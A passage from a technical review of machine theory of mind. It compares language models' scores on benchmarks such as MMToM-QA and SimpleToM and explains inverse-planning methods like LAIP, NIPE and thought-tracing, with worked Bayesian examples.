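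| Type | People | GPT-4V | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | 95.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| False belief | 96.7 | 13.0 | 100 |
| Long-term belief | 100 | 59.0 | 94.0 |
| Goal, true belief | 90.0 | 56.0 | 66.7 |
| Goal, false belief | 91.7 | 26.7 | 90.7 |
| Goal, updated belief | 83.3 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Goal, future actions | 88.9 | 52.0 | 68.0 |

GPT-4V saw frames from the video, while Gemini's prompt presented the scene as a written story. The rise from 13 to 100 per cent on false beliefs is too large for this difference in input alone to explain. On the updated-belief questions, however, Gemini got 2 of 75 right, the same number as GPT-4 got from the text. These questions account for 73 of Gemini's 141 errors on the whole test. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, got one of the 75 right.

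Gemini's input contains the information it needs. With PIP-ToM, a system that records what each person has seen, the same model scored 98.67 per cent on this type.

Updated beliefs cannot explain all of GPT-5.4's errors on the goal questions. It got 151 of the 300 wrong. Even if it missed all 75 updated-belief questions, it also missed at least 76 of the other 225, or about a third.

Small models still make many mistakes about beliefs too. Unaided, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 71.67 per cent on belief questions and InternVL3.5-8B scored 42.67.

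Other tests also show that the older kind of error became less common between GPT-4o and GPT-5. In the false-belief experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, GPT-5 put nearly all the probability on the container that matched the character's belief, while GPT-4o put only 43 per cent there in one condition and about 77 per cent in others. De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning models have become more reliable at finding the right answer but have not acquired a new kind of theory-of-mind reasoning. They cite research in which reinforcement learning made models more likely to give answers that they could already sometimes produce. That might help explain why the updated-belief questions remain so hard, since such training has few correct answers to reinforce when a model almost never produces them.

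Better filtering does not solve the problem with goals. Liao and colleagues list scores for SimToM with GPT-4o of 75.67 per cent on belief questions, 20 points higher than GPT-4o alone, and 26.33 per cent on goal questions, six points lower. One would expect this from a method that has no policy.

### A lower score for the same model

Qian, Liu and Ji (2026), in *UserHarness*, report a much lower result for GPT-5.4. They used only the text and compared direct answers with two other prompts. In "paradox" prompting, the model assumes each answer in turn and looks for contradictions. In "ledger" prompting, it organises its reasoning under headings for the environment, observations, beliefs, goals and actions. The table gives overall accuracy on MMToM-QA in per cent:

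| Model | Direct | Paradox | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.67 | 63.33 | 62.83 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 35.00 | 43.50 | 34.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.17 | 67.50 | 69.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.33 | 46.67 | 48.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.50 | 48.00 | 47.00 |

GPT-5.4's direct score is about 25 points below its average of 73.84 in Liao and colleagues' results, and almost the same as GPT-4's in 2024. Missing video can explain some of the difference, but people lost only about ten points without it. The settings may also matter. Qian and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. De Haan and colleagues note that many reasoning models don't support this setting, so GPT-5.4 may have answered with its extended reasoning switched off. Changing only the prompt changed its score by nearly 15 points, so neither score is a fixed measure of what GPT-5.4 can do.

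None of these prompts brought any model up to the 82.5 per cent that people scored from the text. Several scores are well below 50 per cent, which again suggests systematic errors. The ledger prompt lists every ingredient that inverse planning uses, but the model still has to keep the record and draw the conclusion in ordinary prose. Qian and colleagues' own method, UserHarness, instead converts the story into an explicit record and rejects answers that would require a person to know something they had not observed. With Claude Opus, it averaged 95.94 per cent over five theory-of-mind tests, including MMToM-QA.

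### How far the test favours inverse planning

BIP-ALM's lead over the prompting methods in 2024 depended partly on fine-tuning with videos made with the same kind of planner as the test, whereas GPT-4 had at most two examples. Without fine-tuning, BIP-ALM scored at most 61 per cent from the text with either GPT-J or LLaMA 2, less than GPT-4 scored with SymbolicToM or with two examples. These are still good scores for models far smaller than GPT-4.

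The answers come from that kind of planner too. A method that assumes people plan this way has an advantage, because an explanation counts as wrong if the planner would not have acted on it. The human results are a useful check on this because participants had no access to the planner, and for every question in the sample, a majority of them agreed with its answer.

The seven types also make the answers predictable. In a belief question, the right answer is that the person thinks the object is in the container if they are about to open it, and that they think it isn't if they passed the container by. A short program could use this rule to get every belief question right without any theory of mind. There is no direct evidence that GPT-5.4 or Gemini uses it, but their high belief scores don't rule it out. An equally simple rule works for the updated-belief questions, which is to choose the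 object that isn't in the container, but the models evidently don't follow it.

The separate test with human players answers part of the objection about the planner, because real people chose the actions. BIP-ALM held up well there with both video and text. From the text alone, the picture is less favourable to it:

| Method | Main test | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 48.0 | 50.9 |
| SimToM | 52.5 | 56.7 |
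| SymbolicToM | 63.0 | 53.3 |
| BIP-ALM, GPT-J | 71.7 | 62.6 |
| BIP-ALM, LLaMA 2 | 70.5 | 67.9 |

BIP-ALM still leads, but the advantage of its GPT-J version over SimToM shrinks from 19 points to 6. With only 120 questions, chance could shift each score by four or five points, so a 6-point lead could be due to chance. SymbolicToM loses almost ten points and falls behind SimToM.

The models' typical errors also appear when the players are human. GPT-4 answered all the true-belief questions correctly but only about a third of the false-belief ones. It got 2 of the 15 updated-belief questions right, and none with SymbolicToM. The failures are therefore not caused only by a planner's odd behaviour. This is only a partial reply, though, because Jin and colleagues generated the questions and answers for these videos the same way as before. They also assigned the players their goals, which removes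 much of the variety in what people want at home.

### Recognising a belief and using it

MMToM-QA has no question about whether the woman who opened the cabinet knows there are chips in it. When a model wrongly answers that she wants chips, it may have failed to infer what she knows, or inferred it and failed to use it. Saxena and colleagues set out to separate the ability to infer what someone knows, which they call explicit theory of mind, from the ability to use that inference, which they call applied theory of mind.

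Their clearest evidence comes from SimpleToM, a test with 1,147 two-sentence stories and three two-option questions about each. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary takes it to the cashier. The explicit question asks whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould. One applied question asks whether she will pay or report the mould. The other says that she paid and asks whether that was reasonable.

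Saxena and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They also tried a reminder, which the creators of SimpleToM had introduced. The model answers the question about awareness, and the researchers put that question and the model's own answer into the prompt for the other two. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent without the reminder, then with it:

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
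|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.4, 83.6 | 50.7, 62.0 | 74.0, 85.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4, 99.2 | 28.9, 63.2 | 26.2, 34.0 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 100, 100 | 69.6, 74.8 | 3.1, 17.6 |

Llama almost always answered correctly that Mary doesn't know about the mould, yet it usually predicted that she would act as if she did. Its average over the three questions, 51.5 per cent, doesn't show this difference. The reminder added nothing beyond what the model had already produced, but it raised the score on behaviour by 34 points. In these cases, the model could evidently work out what Mary knew but had not used it to predict what she would do.

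The question about reasonableness is harder to interpret. GPT-oss nearly always called the purchase unreasonable, which is wrong if the question is about Mary's decision given what she knew. But a model could take the question to be about the purchase in hindsight, and paying for mouldy chips is a bad purchase.

The gap between explicit and applied questions was much smaller on OpenToM, a test with longer stories about several characters, where it ranged from 8.5 points to slightly below zero. On DynToM, which follows changes in people's mental states over five scenes, Qwen did better on applied questions than on explicit ones. The size of the gap depends heavily on what a test counts as applying a belief.

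Saxena and colleagues tried prompts in the style of SimToM and SymbolicToM on OpenToM and on HiToM, the test of higher-order beliefs. Accuracy is again in per cent:

| Test and model | Direct answer | SimToM-style | SymbolicToM-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM, Qwen | 40.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 |
| HiToM, Llama | 41.4 | 41.8 | 47.5 |
| HiToM, GPT-oss | 32.6 | 31.7 | 25.7 |
| OpenToM, Qwen | 40.5 | 45.6 | 42.7 |
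| OpenToM, Llama | 42.5 | 48.1 | 48.8 |
| OpenToM, GPT-oss | 35.6 | 34.4 | 28.9 |

The SimToM-style prompt raised Qwen's and Llama's OpenToM scores by five or six points and made little difference elsewhere. The SymbolicToM-style prompt raised Llama's scores by about six points on both tests and lowered GPT-oss's scores by about seven.

These are weak tests of the original methods. In the SimToM version, the model writes notes on what each character observed and believes, and the final prompt includes both the notes and the whole story. The original SimToM leaves the whole story out of that prompt. The SymbolicToM version, in which the model writes its own belief tracker, also keeps the story. Saxena and colleagues did not run either prompt on SimpleToM, where the gap is largest, so the results don't show whether perspective-taking would help a model predict that Mary will pay.

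Answered questions about the same story helped Qwen and Llama more than either prompt did. With them, Llama scored 60.3 per cent on HiToM. With answered questions from other stories, it scored only 42.5, about the same as with no help, so most of its gain must have come from facts about the story in the answers, not from learning how to reason about beliefs. On SimpleToM, answered examples raised Llama's score on behaviour to 66.0 per cent but lowered its score on reasonableness to 14.0, so a model can improve at one use of a belief without improving at another.

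Saxena and colleagues also trained a small set of extra parameters on answered questions before each test question, then reset them. Combined with the reminder on SimpleToM, this added 1.3 to 5.5 points to the models' overall scores, far less than the reminder had added for Llama.

On DynToM, the models received a table with the correct belief, emotion, intention and action for each scene. Qwen's overall score rose from 35.7 to 42.2 per cent, Llama's from 19.7 to 22.0 and GPT-oss's from 13.0 to 14.5. Guessing would score about 14 per cent. Even with the correct mental states, the models usually could not answer questions about how those states were related or had changed.

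All three models are small by 2026 standards, and Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the gap persists in the strongest ones. But the gap also appears in a larger model. They report that in the original SimpleToM experiments, GPT-4o predicted behaviour correctly 49.5 per cent of the time unaided and 82.8 per cent when reminded of its own answer about what the character knew.

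## Checking the likelihoods against exact inference (LAIP and NIPE)

A language model can infer that Mary doesn't know about the mould and still predict that she will act as if she did. A system that gets its action likelihoods from a language model could inherit such errors. MMToM-QA would not show how large the errors are, because a likelihood ratio only has to fall on the right side of 1 for the system to choose correctly. In a very small world, a program can calculate the exact answer, and the developers of a system called LAIP compared their results with it. An earlier system, NIPE, uses the language model only to translate, and a planner calculates the likelihoods.

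### The probability of a wording

A language model scores wordings, and many wordings can describe one action. "Opens the fridge" and "pulls open the refrigerator door" split the probability of a single event. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but it gets a low score because the model assigns a higher probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list.

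Inverse planning avoids part of this problem because it scores the same wording under different hypotheses. If "refrigerator" makes a description ten times less probable than "fridge" whatever the agent wants, the factor of ten appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the likelihood ratio and cancels. The effects of length and rare words cancel in the same way. Holtzman and colleagues showed this with questions about causes. As reasons for a bar closing, "it was 3:30 AM" scored far lower than "it was 3 AM". When they put each reason first and scored the fixed text about the bar closing, the two reasons received similar scores.

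The total probability that the model gives to the available actions does not cancel. Suppose an agent can do three things, and a model gives these invented scores:

| Action | Score, goal A | Score, goal B | Rescaled, goal A | Rescaled, goal B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the fridge | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Open the cabinet | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Leave the room | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
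| Total | 0.04 | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |

If the agent opens the fridge, the raw scores favour goal B by 1.5 to 1. But the scores of the three actions add up to 0.04 under goal A and 0.15 under goal B. The rest of the probability went to other wordings and to text that describes none of these actions. Dividing each score by the total for its goal gives the probability of each action, given that the agent does one of the three. After this step, opening the fridge favours goal A by 2.5 to 1.

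BIP-ALM's ratio uses only the score of the action the person performed, so this error can arise whenever the totals differ. Fine-tuning on actions in a fixed format probably makes the totals more alike. Rescaling requires someone to list the available actions and the model to score them all. It also makes the ratio sensitive to wording again. Suppose the true probabilities of two actions are 0.5 and 0.5 under goal A, and 0.2 and 0.8 under goal B. If the second action has a long name that cuts its score tenfold under both goals, rescaling gives the first action a probability of 0.91 under A and 0.71 under B, and its likelihood ratio falls from 2.5 to about 1.3.

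Associations between words can still affect the scores after comparing hypotheses or rescaling. "Salmon" and "fridge" often occur together, so naming salmon as the goal may raise the score of "open fridge" even for someone who has just looked there. This effect changes with the goal, so it doesn't cancel in the ratio between hypotheses with different goals. It does cancel when the hypotheses share a goal and differ only in belief, but then a place name that appears in just one of the beliefs may raise the score of actions there simply because the name is repeated.

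*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) explains that training models to answer questions adds another distortion. Suppose 70 per cent of people who want milk open the fridge and 30 per cent ask a housemate. Asked what a woman who wants milk will do, a model that tries to give the most accurate answer should say "open the fridge" every time, so its score for that answer should approach 1 even if it has learned the true percentages. If she asked the housemate, that would then look like near-proof that she didn't want milk. Wagner and Abend recommend having the model state the probabilities in its answer, though they acknowledge that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated too.

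### One call for each hypothesis (LAIP)

In LAIP, the language model reasons about what the agent would do and then gives probabilities for its possible actions. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, describe a cycle with four steps:

1. The language model proposes hypotheses about what the agent prefers, with a prior for each.
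2. In a separate call for each hypothesis, it assumes that the hypothesis is true and estimates how likely the agent is to take each action, given what the agent can see.
3. The program rescales these estimates so that they add up to 1.
4. When the agent acts, the program applies Bayes' rule, and the posterior becomes the prior for the next move.

The researchers tested LAIP on a problem like the one with the food trucks. An agent walks through connected rooms towards a Chinese, Mexican or Japanese restaurant. It can see from the start that the Chinese restaurant is open, but it has to walk further to see the Japanese one. In the main example, the agent goes far enough to see the Japanese restaurant, then turns back and eats Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the agent probably likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. If it is open, the same walk suggests weak or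 inconsistent preferences.

To see how the likelihoods produce these conclusions, suppose three hypotheses are equally probable when the agent reaches the turning point: it likes Japanese food best and Chinese second, it likes Japanese best and Mexican second, or it moves at random. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the probabilities of turning back under these hypotheses are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.33. After the agent turns back, the posteriors are about 0.70, 0.04 and 0.26. If the restaurant is open, an agent that likes Japanese food best would rarely turn back. If that probability is 0.02 under both rankings, the posterior for random movement rises to 0.89.

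GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses, each starting with a probability of 5 per cent. The table shows how much probability, in per cent, each method finally gave to the hypotheses that the researchers judged most consistent with the walk. There was one such hypothesis when the restaurant was closed and three when it was open.

| Method | Restaurant closed | Restaurant open |
|---|---|---|
| LAIP | 48.4 | 41.8 |
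| Chain-of-thought | 11.9 | 28.6 |
| ReAct | 3.7 | 21.7 |
| Direct answer | 1.2 | 12.6 |
| Reflexion | 0.3 | 10.4 |

ReAct prompts a model to reason in repeated steps, and Reflexion prompts it to review its own attempts. Both methods raised the probability that the agent preferred Chinese food, which matches what it ate but doesn't explain why it first walked on. When the model answered directly, the right hypotheses ended up with less probability than they started with. The exact percentages depend on which hypotheses are listed, though, because overlapping hypotheses split the probability between them.

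### Comparison with the exact observer

For a stricter test, Gelpí and colleagues gave seven language models the same fixed hypotheses and ten different walks. They also wrote a Bayesian observer that uses no language model. It assumes that the agent gives each restaurant a 95 per cent chance of being open before seeing it, and that it takes the most efficient path to its favourite, apart from a 1 per cent chance of a random move. The table shows how closely each method's posteriors correlated with this observer's:

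| Model | Full LAIP | Model applies Bayes' rule | All steps in one prompt | Chain-of-thought | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.68 | −0.06 | | | |
| Mixtral | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.21 | −0.15 |
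| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.11 |

In both of the first two columns of results, the language model estimates the likelihoods in separate calls. The only difference is that in the second column it also has to combine them with the priors. GPT-4o can do this, but GPT-3.5 loses everything it gained in the first column, so its likelihoods contained useful information that it could not turn into a posterior.

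Gelpí and colleagues say that LAIP was particularly successful with smaller models. That fits the benefit of doing the arithmetic outside the model, although this benefit was statistically significant for only two of the seven models, Mixtral and Gemma 2. But LAIP improved on direct answers more for GPT-4o than for the smaller Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o's distance from the exact posterior, where 0 is a perfect match, fell from 0.112 to 0.015, while Llama 3 8B's fell only from 0.140 to 0.105. Llama 3 8B's likelihoods were evidently still poor, and Bayes' rule can't correct for that.

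A close match to this observer also shows only that the language model makes the same assumptions about efficient walking. The researchers collected no human judgements for these walks.

LAIP also did well on the MMToM-QA questions in which a person opens a container and closes it without taking anything. GPT-4 on its own got almost all of these wrong, but scored 80.4 per cent with LAIP, more than people scored from the text. Each LAIP call gives GPT-4 a forward question, such as what someone who wants chips would do on finding them, and BigToM had already suggested that GPT-4 was much better at forward questions than backward ones.

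LAIP averaged 67.5 per cent on goal questions, compared with 61.7 per cent for BIP-ALM with GPT-J. But it scored only 46.6 per cent, about 21 points below BIP-ALM, on questions that included a statement that the person didn't think a certain object was in the container ahead. If the output of a language-model call doesn't reflect that statement, walking towards the container counts as evidence that the person wants what is in it, which is the wrong answer.

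### When the action isn't on the list

LAIP can also propose the possible actions itself rather than rely on a fixed list. In a final study, an AI-simulated office worker, Alice, chose meals in four scenes while the observer tried to infer her tastes. She picked Thai food when she had a wide choice. In the other scenes she was in the office food court, in a small town with little but fast food, or ill. LAIP gave 37 per cent of the probability to two of her real preferences, Thai and Indian food. The direct answer gave them less than 5 per cent and favoured cheap, plain or comforting food. LAIP could discount the fast food because almost anyone in that town would have eaten it. The study covers one story about one simulated person, so it illustrates the method more than it tests it.

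Alice's action may not match any of the six actions the model proposed for each scene. LAIP therefore measures how similar her action's wording is to each proposal and converts the similarities into weights with a softmax, which raises e to the power of each number and rescales the results to add up to 1. This can greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose her action's similarity is 0.9 to the right proposal and 0.3 to each of the other five. The right proposal then gets a weight of 0.27, and the others get 0.15 each. If the right proposal has probability 0.8 under one hypothesis and 0.1 under another, the likelihood ratio should be 8, but averaging with these weights reduces it to about 1.5.

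For each structure that a human partner might be trying to build, the robot system in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses one language-model call to predict the partner's actions and another to judge how compatible those predictions are with what the partner has done. The second call can match actions that are worded differently, but its compatibility score need not behave like a probability.

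With 20 hypotheses and four moves, LAIP makes at least 80 language-model calls. Gelpí and colleagues suggest keeping a smaller set of hypotheses and revising it as evidence arrives. They also warn that a language model may propose stereotyped hypotheses, which LAIP would then weigh as serious candidates using Bayes' rule. The method makes most sense when nobody can write down the rules of the situation but a language model can predict fairly well how people behave in it.

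### Leaving the likelihoods to a planner (NIPE)

When the rules are known, a planner can apply them exactly. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, used GPT-3.5 only to translate stories into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation that specifies when each action is possible and what it changes. A program generates a map that fits the translated description, and a planner finds the most efficient route to each goal. The likelihoods come from a noisily rational policy like the one Baker and colleagues used, and the prior favours goals that are easier to reach.

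The stories describe a game show in which Alice tries to reach a gold, silver or bronze trophy. In one, the gold trophy is 2 steps east of her, the silver 3 steps south and the bronze 5 steps south. Alice walks 4 steps south, passing the silver. People and NIPE both inferred that she wanted the bronze. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when asked directly, favoured the silver.

Suppose each step and each pick-up costs 1, there are no obstacles, and β, which sets how reliably Alice chooses the lower-cost option, is 1. The total cost is then 4 for the silver trophy and 6 for the bronze. NIPE makes the prior proportional to 1 divided by the cost, which favours silver over bronze by three to two. The first three steps are equally good for both trophies, so they leave these odds unchanged while nearly ruling out gold. The fourth step has probability 0.56 if Alice wants bronze but only 0.09 if she wants silver,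 because she could have picked up the silver trophy where she stood. This step raises the probability of bronze from 0.40 to about 0.81.

Ying, Collins and colleagues recruited 46 people to rate how likely each trophy was in a sample of 18 such stories. NIPE's posteriors correlated with the average ratings at 0.93, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4's direct ratings and 0.10 for GPT-3.5's. NIPE used GPT-3.5 as its translator, so the improvement from 0.10 to 0.93 came from using the same language model for the easier task of translation instead of direct rating.

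The planner helped most with unfamiliar rules. In some stories, a key opens any door that is not its own colour. If the gold and silver trophies are behind a green door and the bronze is behind a red one, picking up a red key means that Alice doesn't want the bronze. GPT-3.5's ratings on these stories correlated negatively with people's, as if the ratings were based on keys matching their doors, and GPT-4's correlation was close to zero. NIPE encodes the rule as a condition on the action of unlocking a door, so the planner applies it regardless of how keys usually work.

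The researchers excluded six participants who usually disagreed with the majority about the most likely trophy, which may have made the human ratings easier to fit. They also gave GPT-3.5 examples of correct translations from the same game and discarded invalid code. Valid code can still state the wrong rule, and NIPE would then run exact inference on an incorrect model of the game.

### What newer models do with the rules

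A direct test of later models suggests that some can now do much of the planner's work. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, gave models the rules already written in PDDL, along with candidate goals and some of an agent's actions. The models had to assign each goal a probability. For comparison, a conventional program checked how many of each goal's landmarks had appeared, a landmark being an action that anyone pursuing the goal must take at some point. The table shows how often, in per cent, the true goal was among those with the highest score:

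| Method | 10% of actions observed | 50% observed | All observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8 | 69.0 | 98.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 76.7 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 45.5 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 36.4 | 44.8 |

GPT-4o did no better after seeing every action than after seeing a tenth of them, so it was barely using the evidence. GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model, nearly matched the landmark program. Its early lead over the program is partly due to the scoring, because with a tenth of the actions it named almost five goals on average, compared with the program's 1.3. GPT-5.4 did worst on the longest plans, finding the goal only 54 per cent of the time even after seeing every action. It had to give its scores before its explanation, which may have made it less accurate.

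Another way to avoid both the planner and the language model's likelihoods is to have the model write small programs that imitate the agent. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), each candidate program predicts one action at each step. That action gets a probability of 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally. With five possible actions and ε at 0.1, the predicted action has probability 0.9 and each of the others 0.025. The probabilities add up to 1, and running a program takes little compute. But a small detour lowers a program's likelihood as much as an absurd mistake does, whereas a planner gives the worse mistake a lower probability.

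### Scoring instructions and planning movements

The probability of a wording is the right quantity when the observation is something a person said. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) studies a human and a robot who work together to collect one of four coloured gems. The human gives the robot an instruction, and then both start to move. An observer has to infer which gem they want.

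For each gem, a planner finds the best joint plan, and a program picks out the robot's actions worth mentioning, such as unlocking a door. GPT-3 Curie then scores how likely the human's instruction is as a request for those actions. The planner also supplies the likelihoods of the movements, and Bayes' rule combines them with the likelihood of the instruction.

In one scene, the human can reach the green gem without help. The red gem is nearest a red door, and the yellow and blue gems are nearest a blue door. "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" makes the yellow and blue gems more likely at once, but only later movements can distinguish between them. The table shows the average probability given to the true goal across 20 scenes:

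| Observer | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with the instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Model, with the instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| People, movements only | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, movements only | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The correlation between the model's inferences and people's was 0.97 with the instructions and 0.93 without them. It was 0.87 when people heard the instructions but the model ignored them.

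The researchers decided by hand which actions were worth mentioning, and they assumed the human always has the best plan in mind. They also found that the inference could go wrong if the human stood still for a few extra steps. The combination suits settings like this one, where movements follow strict rules but people can phrase a request however they like.

### Supplying the options and their costs

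A planner for a game show has no means of working out whether two colleagues would bite from the same burrito. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, had Llama 3.3 70B propose what else two people could have done, usually two to four alternatives. It then rated each action for how well it achieved their goal, how much effort it took and how much it exposed them to each other. A short formula turns these ratings into a value:

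value = w₁ × desire × goal satisfaction − w₂ × effort − w₃ × risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Here risk is the rating for exposure. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part matters, and γ controls how quickly discomfort falls as a relationship becomes more intimate. A softmax over the alternatives gives the action likelihoods, so they add up to 1. The observer can then use Bayes' rule to infer desire, intimacy or the physical situation, depending on what they already know.

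Suppose two people can leave without eating, fetch a knife and divide the burrito, or take turns biting it. They want it fairly badly, with desire at 0.8. With invented weights of 4, 3 and 3 and γ at 1, and with biting as the only risky option, the probability that they take turns biting is:

| Where the knife is | Intimate pair (0.9) | Formal pair (0.1) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby (effort 0.5) | 0.74 | 0.20 | 3.6 |
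| Far away (effort 1) | 0.89 | 0.43 | 2.1 |

Sharing bites is evidence of intimacy in both cases, but it is weaker evidence when the knife is far away, because the inconvenience of fetching the knife also explains why they didn't use it.

People reason in much the same way. In six experiments, Chen and colleagues measured how much 1,554 participants changed their minds after reading what a pair of people did. The model's predictions correlated with the average changes at about 0.99, both for food and for other kinds of exposure, such as sharing a blanket or discussing salaries. A version without the discomfort term couldn't infer intimacy, and a version with only that term missed the effects of desire and effort.

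These correlations are for averages across 16 stories. Individual answers varied much more, and the experimental conditions accounted for 21 to 48 per cent of their variation. The researchers also changed the model after seeing its errors, giving more weight to alternatives that were relevant to the question. The preregistered full model predicted individual answers no better than the version without discomfort in two of the six experiments, both of which had people infer desire and physical effort together.

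A researcher has to decide which kinds of cost the method considers, and in these experiments the weights also had to be fitted to human answers. But weights fitted to the food stories carried over to the other stories, with a correlation of 0.98. The ratings come from a language model told to answer as an ordinary American adult, and the stories and participants were also American. In places where people routinely eat from a shared dish or discuss their salaries, the same ratings would lead the method to infer intimacy from ordinary politeness.

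## Asking the model to rate how likely an action was (thought-tracing)

Thought-tracing, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2025, requires a rating only for the action the agent took, whereas LAIP requires a probability for every action the agent might take. The language model reads a hypothesis about the agent's thoughts and rates how likely the action was given that hypothesis, using six grades from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The model also writes the hypotheses, in ordinary sentences, so nobody has to supply a list of goals, actions or answers.

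### Following a few guesses at a time

Hypotheses written in ordinary sentences can't all be listed, so the observer cannot score every one. Thought-tracing borrows its structure from sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that use a small set of weighted guesses to track something hidden as it changes over time. For example, someone could follow a cat through a dark house by sound, using ten pins on a floor plan to mark where it might be. At each sound, they move every pin to somewhere the cat could have gone and give more weight to the pins near the sound. Now and then, they move the pins with the least weight next to those with the most.

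In thought-tracing the guesses are sentences about what the agent thinks, and there are four of them. The procedure is:

1. The model marks the sentences of the story in which the agent does or says something. The rest describe the state of the world. For conversations and household searches, a fixed rule does this sorting.
2. The model writes down what the agent perceived of each state and during each action.
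3. At the first step the model writes four hypotheses, which start with equal weights. At each later step it extends every hypothesis into a new one, using the story up to and including the agent's latest action.
4. The model grades how likely that action was under each hypothesis. The program turns the grades into numbers and rescales them into weights that add up to 1.
5. If too few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the program draws four new ones at random from the current set, in proportion to their weights.
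6. If the hypotheses have become too alike, the model rewords them.
7. At the end, the model summarises the hypotheses for each step, giving more attention to those with more weight.

Tracing produces a copy of the story with notes added. For example, a sentence in which David opens and closes a cabinet is followed by a note that he saw it was empty and another that he had thought the object might be there. The model then answers the question using both the annotated story and the original. It does the tracing before it receives any question, so the same trace can be used for every question about David.

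### One round of weights

Suppose David is searching a kitchen and opens the fridge. The table uses 0.9 for the top grade and 0.05 for the bottom one, because Kim and colleagues describe them as around 90 per cent and below 10 per cent. The value for "unlikely", 0.2, is invented.

| Hypothesis | Grade | Number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants milk and thinks it is in the fridge | very likely | 0.90 | 0.75 |
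| He wants a wine glass and thinks it is in a cabinet | unlikely | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| He wants a book and thinks it is in the living room | very unlikely | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| He has given up and is about to leave | very unlikely | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The numbers add up to 1.20, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. To decide whether to draw new hypotheses, the program checks the effective sample size, which estimates how many of the four hypotheses still carry substantial weight. The usual formula is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. The result ranges from 4, when the weights are equal, to 1, when a single hypothesis has all the weight. Here it is 1 / 0.594, or about 1.7. This is below the threshold of 2, so the program draws again, and on average three of the four new hypotheses will be copies of the one about milk.

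If the action had also been rated "very likely" under the wine-glass hypothesis, the effective sample size would have been 2.2 and all four hypotheses would have survived. When the three weaker hypotheses have equal weights, the program redraws only if the action is at least about six and a half times as likely under the leading hypothesis as under each of the others.

Duplicate hypotheses waste effort, so the program then measures how much wording the hypotheses share and rewords them if they overlap too much. It uses Jaccard similarity, normally the number of different words two texts have in common divided by the number that appear in either. The threshold of 0.25 is low enough to catch hypotheses that name different goals. "David wants the milk in the fridge" and "David wants the juice in the fridge" score 5/7, or 0.71. When the program finds three copies of the milk hypothesis, rewording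 only produces three versions of the same guess, whereas this step in ordinary sequential Monte Carlo changes the guesses.

### Grades instead of token probabilities

Kim and colleagues report that the six grades performed better and more stably than the probability the model assigns to the text of the action, which BIP-ALM uses, but they give no figures for the comparison. One likely reason is that a text probability depends on the wording as well as the action. Grades also work with models whose providers don't reveal token probabilities.

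But six grades are coarse, so an action that is 1.3 times as likely under one goal as under another, like Karen's two steps at the oven, may well get the same grade under both. Ten independent actions of that strength should favour the right goal by almost fourteen to one, but that evidence is lost if each action gets equal grades. The bottom grade also hides large differences, because it treats an action with a probability of 9 per cent the same as one that would almost never happen. With the numbers in the table, no single action can shift the odds between two hypotheses by more than a factor of 18.

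The grades for different actions also need not add up to 1. A model can rate it very likely that someone who wants milk will open the fridge, and just as likely that they will first ask a housemate. LAIP prevents this by rescaling its estimates across the possible actions, whereas thought-tracing rescales only across hypotheses.

### What the weights leave out

In sequential Monte Carlo, each guess gets an importance weight, which corrects for the way the program came up with the guess. Leaving out the state and the perceptions, it is:

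new weight ∝ old weight × P(action | new hypothesis) × P(new hypothesis | old hypothesis) / Q(new hypothesis | old hypothesis, action)

Q is the probability that the model would write this hypothesis after reading about the action. Thought-tracing keeps only P(action | new hypothesis). Kim and colleagues say they dropped the full weights for simplicity, since calculating them would require token probabilities.

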